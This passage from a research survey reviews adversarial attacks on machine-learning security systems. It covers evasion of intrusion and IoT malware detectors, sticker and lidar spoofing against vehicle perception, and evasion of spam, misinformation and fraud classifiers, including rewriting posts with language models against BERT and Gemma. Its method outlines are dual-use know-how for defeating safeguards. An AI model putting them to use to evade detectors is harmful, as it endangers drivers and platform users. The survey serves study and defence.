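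An attacker with recordings of normal traffic may evade detectors more successfully. TANTRA, a 2022 attack that Ennaji and colleagues describe, trains a neural network on the delays between a target network's normal packets and retimes malicious packets to match. It reportedly evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average.

### Old datasets and unfamiliar models

NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of data prepared for a contest in 1999. Grini and colleagues present their findings as relevant to connected devices, but the data are older than almost all such devices. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) still uses NSL-KDD, along with UNSW-NB15, which dates from 2015. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, 2026) uses CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices. As with the water testbeds, an attack's success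 on such data is a poor guide to how often it would work elsewhere, in this case against current traffic.

Even in newer datasets, results can differ for attacks with the same name. Ennaji and colleagues' method had practically no effect on distributed denial of service in ToN-IoT and a very large effect in DataSense. The DataSense attacks tie up the server by holding connections open with a trickle of packets instead of flooding it. Some windows therefore contain so few packets that a small delay can change or empty them. An operator who knew only the ToN-IoT result would have badly underestimated the danger.

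Adversarial traffic made to evade one type of model can also evade other types. Debicha and colleagues made adversarial flows on four types of surrogate model and tested each set on four types of target. On average, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 49% of the flows, the decision tree 52%, the random forest 53% and XGBoost 64%. Flows made on a random forest were the hardest for all four targets to detect, so an attacker did not need to guess the target's type. As in ConAML's water test, however, the attacker and defender split one dataset between them, and their models' ordinary performance differed by only about one percentage point.

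Transfer was much weaker in Grini and colleagues' experiments, where few valid examples made on a simple neural network fooled convolutional ones. When they used a convolutional network as the surrogate, four of the attacks produced no valid examples. According to *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), it is still unclear why some designs fail more badly than others, and researchers rarely examine the causes.

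### From stored records to live traffic

An attack can lose its effect when the altered numbers are turned back into packets. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) reports this result for PANDA, a framework that converts 235 packets into a greyscale image with one row per packet. Its attack changes only the 32 columns that encode the time between packets. While the altered images were still in memory, they clearly shifted the detector's score. After the researchers saved them as an ordinary packet recording and read it back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values.

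Bunzel and Siwakoti explain that saving the changes to a recording partly undoes them, because a recording stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps must move forward. The encoding may also contribute, because each column holds a binary digit but the attack moved digits by up to 0.5, producing fractional values that don't correspond to any time. The result doesn't show that timing attacks in general would fail, since Ennaji and colleagues' attack and TANTRA shift packets by amounts that a recording can store.

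Saving altered traffic to a file is still a much easier test than sending it through a working network, where a server may respond differently to delayed packets, routers add their own delays, and TCP may resend packets that seem lost. Ennaji and colleagues worked with recordings, in which the other side's packets stay the same whatever the attacker does. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) limits the changes to features an attacker can control, but acknowledges that its examples may still contain fractional packet counts, inconsistent totals or flows that no longer do any harm. Nassiri similarly treats evasion results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not proof that an attacker could generate the traffic. The high success rates reported in 2026 are best read the same way until someone reproduces them on a live network.

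### Malware for connected devices

A malware detector can examine a program without running it. One method divides the program's instructions into blocks that always run from start to finish, then builds a control-flow graph in which the nodes are blocks and the edges show which block can follow which. Software then summarises the graph in numbers for the classifier, such as the number of nodes and edges, the lengths of the shortest paths, and the density (the share of possible edges that exist).

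These features constrain each other just as flow features do. If edges have a direction and no node links to itself, a graph with 10 nodes and 18 edges has a density of 18/90, or 0.20. With 12 nodes and 22 edges, the density has to be 22/132, or about 0.17. Turning altered features back into a program is harder still. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, note that changing an arbitrary byte can make a program crash, and that replacing an instruction to write a file with one to read it changes what the program does. The altered program also has to work with any input it might receive on the victim's device.

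*Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems* (2019) illustrates the difference between editing a program's features and editing the program itself. Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 23 graph features from 2,281 malicious and 276 harmless programs for connected devices. It was 97.13% accurate, although labelling every program malicious would have achieved 89%. Six standard attacks on the features alone caused misclassification rates of 86% to 100%. One of them changed an average of 22.56 of the 23 features, and none guaranteed that a working program with the new features could exist.

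Their second method combined a malicious program with a complete harmless one, adding a condition so that only the original part would run. The detector's features then described both programs together. The misclassification rate depended on the size of the added program:

| Direction of the error | Smallest added graph | Median graph | Largest graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classified as harmless | 7.67% (2 nodes) | 95.48% (24 nodes) | 100% (455 nodes) |
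| Harmless program classified as malware | 30.65% (1 node) | 57.60% (64 nodes) | 88.04% (367 nodes) |

The 24-node result is the most worrying because it needed only a modest amount of extra code. However, each percentage comes from adding a single program, and another of the same size might work less well. Abusnaina and colleagues state that the altered programs keep their function and illustrate the method with a short example, but they do not describe running the altered malware. A detector might defeat the attack by first removing code that can never run. The attack would then fail Pierazzi and colleagues' condition that an alteration must survive processing. Some of the researchers behind the attack later built Soteria to detect such adversarial examples (cited in *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis*, 2025).

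Researchers have since attacked other kinds of program graph. *IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2023) targeted phone apps, because people often control household devices through them and a malicious app can give an attacker a way in. Its attack adds dummy relationships to a graph of the system functions that an app uses, and is meant to preserve the original ones. *PhantomCall* (2026) extended this work to graphs of which functions call each other, and *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) extended it to detectors that use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Attacks on programs are in one respect easier to verify than attacks on traffic, because a researcher can run the altered program on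 an isolated device and see whether it still works.

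## Misleading a vehicle's perception, and what the vehicle then does

An attacker's sticker on a road sign has to mislead a car's camera under conditions the attacker does not control. The car also takes many pictures of the sign as it approaches, so causing one misreading may not be enough. Even if the car misreads the sign every time, the error causes harm only if it changes how the car or its driver behaves.

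### What a physical adversarial example must survive

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to show that adversarial examples can work in the physical world, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). In 2016 they printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still got them wrong. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, went further and altered real road signs. They list what such an alteration has to survive:

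- The camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, in different light and weather, and sometimes through dirt.
- The attacker can change the sign but not the background, which attacks on image files often alter too.
- The change must be large enough for the camera to pick up, so it cannot be as faint as many digital perturbations.
- Printers cannot reproduce every colour and get others slightly wrong.

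Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for one perturbation δ that works across many pictures of the sign. It minimises

λ‖*M*δ‖ + *N* + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*δ)), *y*\*).

The pictures *x*ᵢ include real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and copies that software has cropped, brightened or distorted. *T*ᵢ moves and turns the perturbation to match the sign in each picture. The loss *J* is small when the classifier *f* gives the attacker's chosen wrong label *y*\*, so minimising its average favours a pattern that works in most conditions over one that works perfectly from a single spot. The mask *M* confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, λ sets the penalty for a large change, and *N* penalises colours that a printer cannot produce.

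Eykholt and colleagues tested the method on two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and one on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. They wanted the classifiers to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They photographed each altered sign at 15 combinations of distance and angle, then filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

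| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in still photographs | Success in frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The attacker had white-box access to both classifiers, and the researchers cut the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it, which also helped the attacker. With roughly random cropping, the black and white stickers made the American classifier report the intended speed limit in 70% of cases and get the sign wrong in some way in 90%. The corresponding figures for the German classifier were 60% and 100%.

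A real car's images are not already cropped to the sign, so it uses a detector, a model that finds and names objects in the whole image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that the stickers did not fool the standard detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method to attack a detector called YOLO. The dispute did not settle whether such attacks would work on a car that people could buy.

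### Four cars from the showroom

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) investigated that question in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that recognised both. The researchers did not disclose which result belonged to which car.

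The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including the adapted version of Eykholt's. They had no access to the cars' models, so they computed each attack on two public surrogate models, printed the results and drove each car past the altered signs. Three attacks, two surrogates and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and they tried each one three times.

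Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models was 51.6%. Both successful attacks were on the same car's stop-sign recognition. One used Eykholt's method, which had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper.

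Commercial systems are not immune, since an attack made without any access to one of them succeeded against it every time. But success on research models is a poor guide to success on a particular car. The overall rate averages very unequal cases, so it does not mean that each car misses about one altered sign in 15.

Three runs per combination are also too few to establish that an attack never works. An attack that succeeded half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. All the tests were run at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

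The tests measured what each car displayed to its driver, not whether the car stopped. An attentive driver can still see the real sign, so a missing dashboard symbol matters most when the driver relies on it or when the car acts on signs automatically.

### Remembering a sign after it leaves view

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was one reason the attacks failed. To test for it, they showed a stationary car an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

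This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work every time the car might recognise and store the sign. It makes inventing a sign easier, since one false detection is enough. Suppose the approach contains *m* such opportunities and an attack succeeds at each with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a sign = *q*ᵐ,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ.

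With *q* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is about 3%, and the chance of inventing one is about 97%. A researcher who reported only the average over all pictures would give both attacks a success rate of 50%.

The full version of the formula lets *q* vary with distance and derives *m* from the car's speed and the time the car needs to store a sign. Wang and colleagues applied this version to measurements of the three hiding attacks at distances up to 30 metres. The transfer results are averages over six other models.

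| Hiding attack | White-box: average per frame | White-box: with memory | Transfer: average per frame | Transfer: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and others, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and others, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and others, 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The first attack hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and this low rate largely determines the result when the rates are multiplied together. Robust Physical Perturbations minimises an average loss, so good results at some distances can offset a bad result at another. None of the three attacks was designed for a car with this kind of memory, and an attack designed for one might do better.

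The formula may also understate an attacker's chance of success. It counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it, but a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 9 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard and without delay. Recognising a stop sign from 6 metres away would therefore be too late. Treating successive pictures as independent also makes hiding a sign look harder than it is, because the pictures are similar and a pattern that works in one is likely to work in the next.

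Memory of earlier signs cannot explain all of the commercial results either. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that an attack fooled had it. Differences between the cars' models must therefore matter too, but outsiders cannot inspect those models.

How a car combines camera frames can matter as much as an attack's success rate in each frame. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. If an attack succeeded independently in 84.8% of frames, it would win a majority of ten frames about 99% of the time. If one correct reading were enough to defeat the attack, as it is when an attack tries to hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it has detected, it would succeed over those ten frames only about 19% of the time.

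### False and missing objects in lidar

Many automated vehicles also use lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker near the road can interfere by sending laser pulses of their own. An injection attack adds points that look like an object, and a removal attack disrupts the real reflections so that an object disappears. Neither attack requires knowledge of the detector that processes the points.

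The equipment for these attacks has improved quickly. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) cite demonstrations that injected 140 points in 2020, 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025, the last using electromagnetic interference. Their own benchmark, which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name, simulates injection and removal attacks on 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. In the injection tests, the simulation places a recorded vehicle as a phantom 15 to 20 metres ahead for about three seconds at a time, either moving with the car or standing still. In the removal tests, it deletes most or all of the points in a sector around a real vehicle, at rates other researchers had measured with real equipment.

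The table shows four of the nine detectors tested. Accuracy is the standard object-detection score, out of 100, without an attack. The phantoms are the densest ones and are stationary.

| Detector | Accuracy | Phantoms detected | Real vehicles missed: 20° sector, all points removed | Real vehicles missed: 60° sector, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one scan | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
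| LoGoNet, one scan and camera images | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| MSF, eight scans | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors tended to cope better with missing points but accepted more phantoms. Detectors that can recognise a vehicle from a few remaining points may also recognise one from a few false points. Zhang, Panse and colleagues suggest a more specific cause in how detectors are trained. Developers often paste recorded vehicles into other scenes to give a detector more examples, which closely resembles an injection attack. To separate this from the effect of memory, they added a memory module to one detector. With the module, removal attacks succeeded less often, but injection attacks succeeded more often in five of six settings. This is consistent with their explanation, but they do not report a direct test, which would train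 the same detector with and without the pasted vehicles.

LoGoNet, the only one of the nine that combines lidar with a camera (sensor fusion), accepted slightly more phantoms as real than CenterPoint did and missed every vehicle whose points the attack had completely removed. Fusion should help when an attacker interferes with only one sensor, because the other still shows the real scene, but adding a camera does not guarantee protection if the model has learned to rely mainly on the lidar. One model is too little evidence to judge fusion in general, and a system that flagged disagreement between its sensors might do better.

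When MSF accepted 54% of the phantoms, its standard accuracy score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because the score also covers all the other objects in the scene. A developer who looked only at that score would not know that the car was detecting a nonexistent vehicle directly ahead.

Detectors that use several scans mostly did not rely on earlier ones when the current scan looked wrong. In one removal test, a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans missed about 47% of the targets as soon as the attack affected the current scan, and about 90% once it affected all four. When the current scan was clean again, the miss rate dropped to about 15%, even though the other three were still corrupted. Unlike the memory for road signs, this kind of memory gives the latest observation most of the weight, so it recovers quickly once an attack ends but offers limited protection when one begins.

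All of these results come from simulation, and Zhang, Panse and colleagues say the results still need confirmation with real equipment. They also count a real vehicle as missed if the detector's box overlaps it too little, although a car might still brake for a badly placed box.

Researchers have tested some attacks on real vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that tracks a moving vehicle's lidar and automatically aims a laser at it. Their removal attack sends rapid pulses while the sensor is scanning the target's direction, and they designed it to work even on newer lidars that mark their pulses to distinguish them from false ones. They tested it at night on a closed private road, against a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. A person drove the vehicle for safety,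 and its speed was 5 km/h. The test is much stronger evidence than a simulation that the sensor can be deceived, but at that speed it is weak evidence about whether a fast-moving car would crash.

An attacker may be able to mislead lidar without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to make lidar register phantom obstacles or miss real ones. It reports that these errors disrupted Autoware's object detection and caused hazardous driving, and it used the CARLA driving simulator to try different arrangements safely. Lidar errors can also affect a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which it finds by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. The vehicle may then go the wrong way even if it detects every obstacle correctly. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) scores how vulnerable this matching is to false points and uses the score to guide an attack. It reports the first real-world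 attack of this kind on a lidar-equipped robot travelling a long distance.

### From a false object to a braking car

A detector passes its results to a tracker, which links detections from successive moments into one moving object. A predictor then estimates where that object will go, and a planner decides whether the car should brake, steer or continue. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against cars, drones and ground robots to determine which errors persist through this chain. They model each attack as a graph whose nodes are errors and whose links represent the conditions under which one error causes another.

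In one example, an attacker uses false lidar points to make a car brake hard. The direct method is to create a phantom object so close that the planner has to react at once, but this is difficult against modern sensors at distances under 5 metres. The attacker can instead create a moving phantom farther away. If it appears in enough successive scans, the tracker treats it as a real vehicle, the predictor calculates that it will cross the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

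The later software can therefore make up for weaknesses in the attack. None of the *ATLAS* detectors accepted the phantoms all the time, but a tracker can bridge gaps between detections, because real vehicles also disappear briefly behind other objects. The later software can also stop an attack. A phantom that appears in one scan may never become a track, and a misread speed limit may have no effect if the car also checks a map. In most of the lidar graphs, the error gets past the fusion step only if lidar outweighs the other sensors there. Some researchers have tried to avoid this condition by using a physical object that both the camera and the lidar miss.

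The graphs show which conditions an attack has to meet but not how likely it is to meet them. Two experts independently built each graph by hand and then resolved their differences, so the results depend on their judgement. The review also leaves out vehicles in which a single model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. These vehicles have no separate tracker or planner where an engineer could check whether an error has spread.

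### The car as a state machine

In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint dated November 2026, Choi, Alfeld and Ma consider an attacker who can interfere repeatedly as the car moves from one kind of behaviour to another. They describe the car as a finite state machine, with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Their example has six states: Stopped, Accelerating, Lane Keeping, Decelerating, Passing and Parking. The car uses different models in different states. For example, it might need to recognise lane markings while keeping its lane and kerbs while parking.

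The attacker wants the car to reach a target state, such as Stopped, as soon as possible. If no single manipulation can take it there, the attacker has to choose the intermediate state that would make the next step easiest. Choi and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices with uncertain results. It specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state after an action, and the reward for reaching a state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The solution is a policy, which gives the best action for every state.

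In state *s*, the attacker picks an action *a*† that they want the car to take. The manipulation succeeds with probability α, which can differ between states and actions. If it fails, the car does what it would have done anyway, which is action *a* with probability *P*(*a*|*s*). The probability that the car's next state is *s*′ is therefore

α · 1[*a*† leads to *s*′] + (1 − α) · Σ *P*(*a*|*s*) · 1[*a* leads to *s*′],

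where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum covers all the actions available in state *s*. A reward of 1 for the target state and 0 for every other state, discounted a little for each step of delay, makes an early arrival worth more than a late one.

Suppose the car is in Lane Keeping and can reach Stopped through either Decelerating or Parking. In each of these, it has a natural chance of 0.25 of stopping at the next step. The attacker can force the stop with probability 0.6 in Decelerating and 0.2 in Parking. The chances of stopping become

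Decelerating: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70,

Parking: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40.

If both states are equally easy to reach, the attacker should first push the car towards the Decelerating state. The best manipulation in Lane Keeping therefore depends on weaknesses in models the car is not yet using. A security team that tested only the lane-keeping models could not tell which of those models' errors would help the attacker most.

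In this case, the attacker should favour the state with the larger α, not the smaller one as the preprint states. With a natural chance *p*, the formula gives a total of *p* + α(1 − *p*), which rises with α. The error looks like a slip in the wording, and it does not affect the formula or the general point.

The comparison changes if one state is harder to reach. Suppose the attacker can move the car from Lane Keeping to Decelerating with probability 0.3 and to Parking with probability 0.6, and the car otherwise stays in its lane. The chance of stopping within two steps is then 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 through Decelerating and 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 through Parking. Parking is now the better choice for the attacker, even though the models used in that state are harder to manipulate.

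The effect of a perception error also depends on how the car normally responds to obstacles. An error that stops one car might only make another change lanes, even if both use the same detector. Choi and colleagues describe a car that prefers to drive around obstacles. A phantom obstacle in its lane would make it pass instead of slow down, so an attacker who wanted to slow it would have to make several lanes look blocked.

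This is work in progress, and the preprint reports no experiments on real vehicles. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine and every value of α, but little about the models themselves. They also assume that a failed manipulation has no effect, but in practice it might cause a third action that neither the attacker nor the car's designers intended. The same method could describe other systems built from several models, such as a software assistant that acts on text an attacker has inserted. The preprint leaves open how a designer might change the state machine to resist attack, for instance by adding a fallback controller.

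Memory would also make the model harder to apply to a commercial car. Two cars might both be in Lane Keeping, but if only one has stored a stop sign ahead, they would react differently to the same manipulation. The state would have to include what the car remembers, which could greatly increase the number of states. Researchers would then have to measure α for each state, and the existing road-sign tests, with three runs per combination on a handful of cars, are far too small for that.

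## Evading spam, bot and content classifiers on social platforms

Social platforms constantly accept input from strangers, whereas an attacker who wants to mislead a car has to put something in front of its sensors. The platforms' classifiers assess an account by its behavior, the content of its posts and its ties to other accounts. An attacker can reword a post in seconds, but building a new posting history takes time, and ties to real people usually require those people's consent.

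### Account behaviour

Concone, Gaglio and colleagues, in *AdverSPAM*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a Twitter account belongs to a spammer. These classifiers read 19 features in four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the attacker can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (4 features) | Share of retweets, share of automated posts, spread of posting times | Change the account's habits | High, because the habits are part of how the account works |
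| Content (8) | Links, mentions and hashtags per post, similarity between posts | Add harmless posts, or delete and replace spam | Low for each post, but it takes many posts |
| Interaction (5) | Follower ratio, average reputation of followers | Buy followers, swap them with other users or create them | Money or extra accounts |
| Community (2) | Reputation of the group around the account | Form ties with a different group | Much the same as for interaction |

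Content features are hard to change because many of them are ratios. Suppose 50 of an account's 100 posts contain a link, a ratio of 0.5. To halve the ratio by adding harmless posts, the spammer has to write another 100. Deleting posts with links is quicker, but the spammer has to delete 34 of them, about two-thirds of the spam. An account with 10,000 posts and the same ratio needs about a hundred times as many additions or deletions.

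Adding those posts also lowers the mention ratio and the hashtag ratio, since all three divide by the number of posts. Concone and colleagues call two features semantically dependent if their calculations use some of the same raw data, and statistically correlated if they have a strong linear relationship, whatever the cause. An attack that ignores these relationships can produce a combination of feature values that no account could have. For one spammer in their data, an older image attack called DeepFool produced a link ratio of 0, meaning the account posts no links, and a unique-link ratio of 1, meaning it posts links that are all different.

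AdverSPAM looks for a perturbation that respects both relationships. The attacker trains a linear surrogate model, takes the features *x* of a spam account and looks for altered features *x̃* that minimise

λ‖*x̃* − *x*‖ + (1 − λ)‖*x̃* − *x*_ψ‖.

The first term keeps the altered account close to the original, so that it remains a working spam account. The point *x*_ψ lies directly across the surrogate's decision boundary, at a depth set by ψ. The second term pulls the altered account towards it, which makes the attack more likely to transfer to a classifier with a slightly different boundary. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two aims. The solution must also meet three conditions:

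- It lies on the genuine side of the surrogate's boundary, but no deeper than ψ.
- Every feature stays within its range, which runs from 0 to 1.
- For every pair of semantically dependent features *i* and *j*, the value of *x̃*ⱼ stays within a margin of *m*·*x̃*ᵢ + *q*, the straight line that best fits those two features among real spammers.

As printed, the last condition is weaker than it looks because its margin grows with the number of accounts. The margin is the square root of the sum of the squared errors around the line, not of their average. With 1,000 spammers and the average squared error of 0.032 that Concone and colleagues report, the margin would be about 5.7, too wide to exclude any value of a feature between 0 and 1. Using the average would give a margin of about 0.18. The condition did affect their results, so either their software used the average or a few very closely related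 pairs accounted for most of the effect.

Concone and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the target model. It would be grey-box under Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, because the attacker knows the model's features and can collect similar accounts to train on. The experiment used four surrogate models and twelve targets, including neural networks, support vector machines and random forests. Averaged over the targets, 97% or 98% of the altered spammers passed as genuine, depending on the surrogate. The lowest rate for any single target was 81%, against random forests.

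DeepFool did slightly better than AdverSPAM with three of the four surrogates, averaging 99% or 100%. AdverSPAM's advantage is therefore in the kind of account the attacker has to create. Concone and colleagues measured how much each attack disturbed the correlations between features, and AdverSPAM averaged 0.85, compared with 3.23 for a rival method that also tries to preserve them.

Even AdverSPAM's changes could be hard to make. The largest change to any one feature averaged 0.65 to 0.77 of that feature's range. In the published example, the mention ratio falls from 1 to 0.84, and the average reputation of the account's followers falls from 0.75 to 0.20. If the account had 100 posts with one mention each, the spammer could replace 16 of them with the same text minus the mention, keeping to the old posting rhythm. Lowering the followers' reputation means replacing many of them, and Concone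 and colleagues suggest buying the new ones on a black market. The software does not work out these steps, and no one carried out the attack on a live account. The results are therefore limited to feature space, and Pierazzi and colleagues warn that editing features directly can overstate the danger.

Concone and colleagues believe their work is probably the first on manipulating spam accounts in this way. The claim applies more to the method than to the problem, since *A Survey of Attacks Against Twitter Spam Detectors in an Adversarial Environment* (Imam and Vassilakis, 2019) had already reviewed attacks on such detectors.

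### Misspellings, synonyms and added words

The smallest possible change to a post is one character, so attackers choose from a list of possible edits. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) sorts these attacks by the size of the unit they change.

The smallest edits change single characters. DeepWordBug, a black-box attack, ranks the words by how much each affects the classifier's output, then misspells the most important ones by swapping, replacing, deleting or inserting letters. People can usually still read the result, but the new spelling may not appear in the classifier's training data. HotFlip, a white-box attack, uses the gradient to choose which character to change. The survey also lists two black-box attacks on Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity, and one character-level attack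 on false-news detectors.

Word-level attacks replace a word with a synonym or another near equivalent, and sentence-level attacks add, delete or paraphrase whole sentences. Spam experiments by Dalvi and by Lowd and Meek had already shown how well synonyms and added words could work against linear filters. Added words suit spam, where the recipient can ignore them, better than false news reports, where unrelated sentences may make readers suspicious.

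An attacker who edits false news must also keep its claim intact. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that scores an adversarial example by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: whether the classifier's answer changed, how similar the two texts are in meaning, and how similar they are character by character. An example that doesn't change the answer therefore scores 0. The study found many cases where a single, barely noticeable edit changed the answer. Long texts and unlimited queries helped the attacker. But no attack worked on every text, and many produced garbled writing or text that no longer served the purpose of the misinformation.

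A contest in 2024 used the same score. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a report by one of the entrants, describes three target classifiers for tasks that included detecting propaganda, rumours and false claims about COVID-19. The teams had access to two of the classifiers from the start and could develop their attacks directly against them. The best entries replaced words one at a time with alternatives suggested by a language model. Human judges found that these replacements often changed the meaning of the whole phrase, and finding them could take several thousand queries per text.

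### Posts rewritten by language models

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tried to avoid both problems. Their method, TREPAT, splits a post into fragments and asks a language model to rephrase each one, for example in simpler or more formal language. It then compares the new wording with the old and breaks the difference into separate changes. In one example, "rise of" became "surge in" and "discontent" became "unease". Such changes can span several words, unlike those made by methods that replace one word at a time.

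TREPAT then combines these changes. A long article with 20 possible changes has over a million combinations, which is too many to test. The method keeps the five best versions found so far, adds one more change to each, tests the results and again keeps the best five. If it runs out of changes, it uses the language model to rephrase the best version.

In most tests, the attacker could make only 50 queries for each text. Platforms do not publish their posting limits, so Przybyła and colleagues based this number on estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day. The targets were a small neural network, the language model BERT, and two versions of Google's Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They classified propaganda, claims with evidence, rumours and highly partisan news. TREPAT outperformed earlier attacks under the query limit, especially on long news articles. The language models that rewrote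 the texts had only 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, so the attack does not require a leading commercial model.

The setting still helps the attacker by letting TREPAT rank the versions by how far each one lowers the classifier's probability for the original label. Someone posting on a platform usually learns only whether the post stayed up, and may not learn even that if the platform quietly reduces the post's reach. Fifty real posts would therefore provide much less guidance than fifty scores, and a run of rejected posts might get the account suspended.

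In another respect, BODEGA makes the attacker's task harder than it is in reality, because it penalises every changed character. Przybyła and colleagues found that complete rephrasings usually contained too many changes to be directly useful as adversarial examples. But a moderator never sees the attacker's original text. Someone spreading a false claim only needs a version that makes the same claim and passes the filter, even if it shares no wording with the original. Complete rewriting may therefore be more useful to a real attacker than it is in the benchmark.

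According to *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025), classifiers trained on human writing frequently misclassify toxic text written by language models because it differs from their training data. An attacker can generate such text on demand, so they may not need to search for inputs that evade the classifier.

### Suspicion that spreads along ties

A platform can also classify an account by its connections to other accounts, using methods known as collective classification. It represents accounts as nodes in a graph and their ties as edges, starts with a few accounts whose status it knows, and spreads suspicion or trust from these to their neighbours. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, report that companies had deployed such methods to find fraudulent users. Researchers also use them to find Sybil accounts.

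The method that Wang and Gong attacked gives each account *u* a starting score *q*ᵤ, which is θ for a known fraudulent account, −θ for a known genuine one and 0 for the rest. It then repeatedly calculates

*p*ᵤ = *q*ᵤ + *w* Σ *p*ᵥ,

where the sum covers every account *v* tied to *u*, and *w* sets how strongly suspicion passes along a tie. When the scores settle, the method classifies accounts below zero as genuine.

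The experiments used θ = 0.5 and *w* = 0.01. With these values, an unlabelled account tied to three known fraudulent accounts and one known genuine one scores 0.01 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.01 after one round, so it looks fraudulent. If it gains ties to three more known genuine accounts, its score becomes 0.01 × (1.5 − 2.0) = −0.005 and it looks genuine, even though its owner has not changed any posts. Cutting the ties to the fraudulent accounts instead would also make it look genuine.

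The attacker wants to do this for many accounts at the lowest total cost. Wang and Gong minimise

Σ *B*ᵤᵥ*C*ᵤᵥ + λ Σ *p*ᵤ,

where *B*ᵤᵥ is 1 if the attacker adds or removes the tie between *u* and *v*, *C*ᵤᵥ is the cost of doing so, and the second sum covers the accounts the attacker wants to hide. In this formula, λ sets how much a lower suspicion score is worth compared with a lower cost. Adding a tie to an account *v* changes *u*'s score by about *w*·*p*ᵥ, so the best new contacts are trusted accounts that are cheap to reach.

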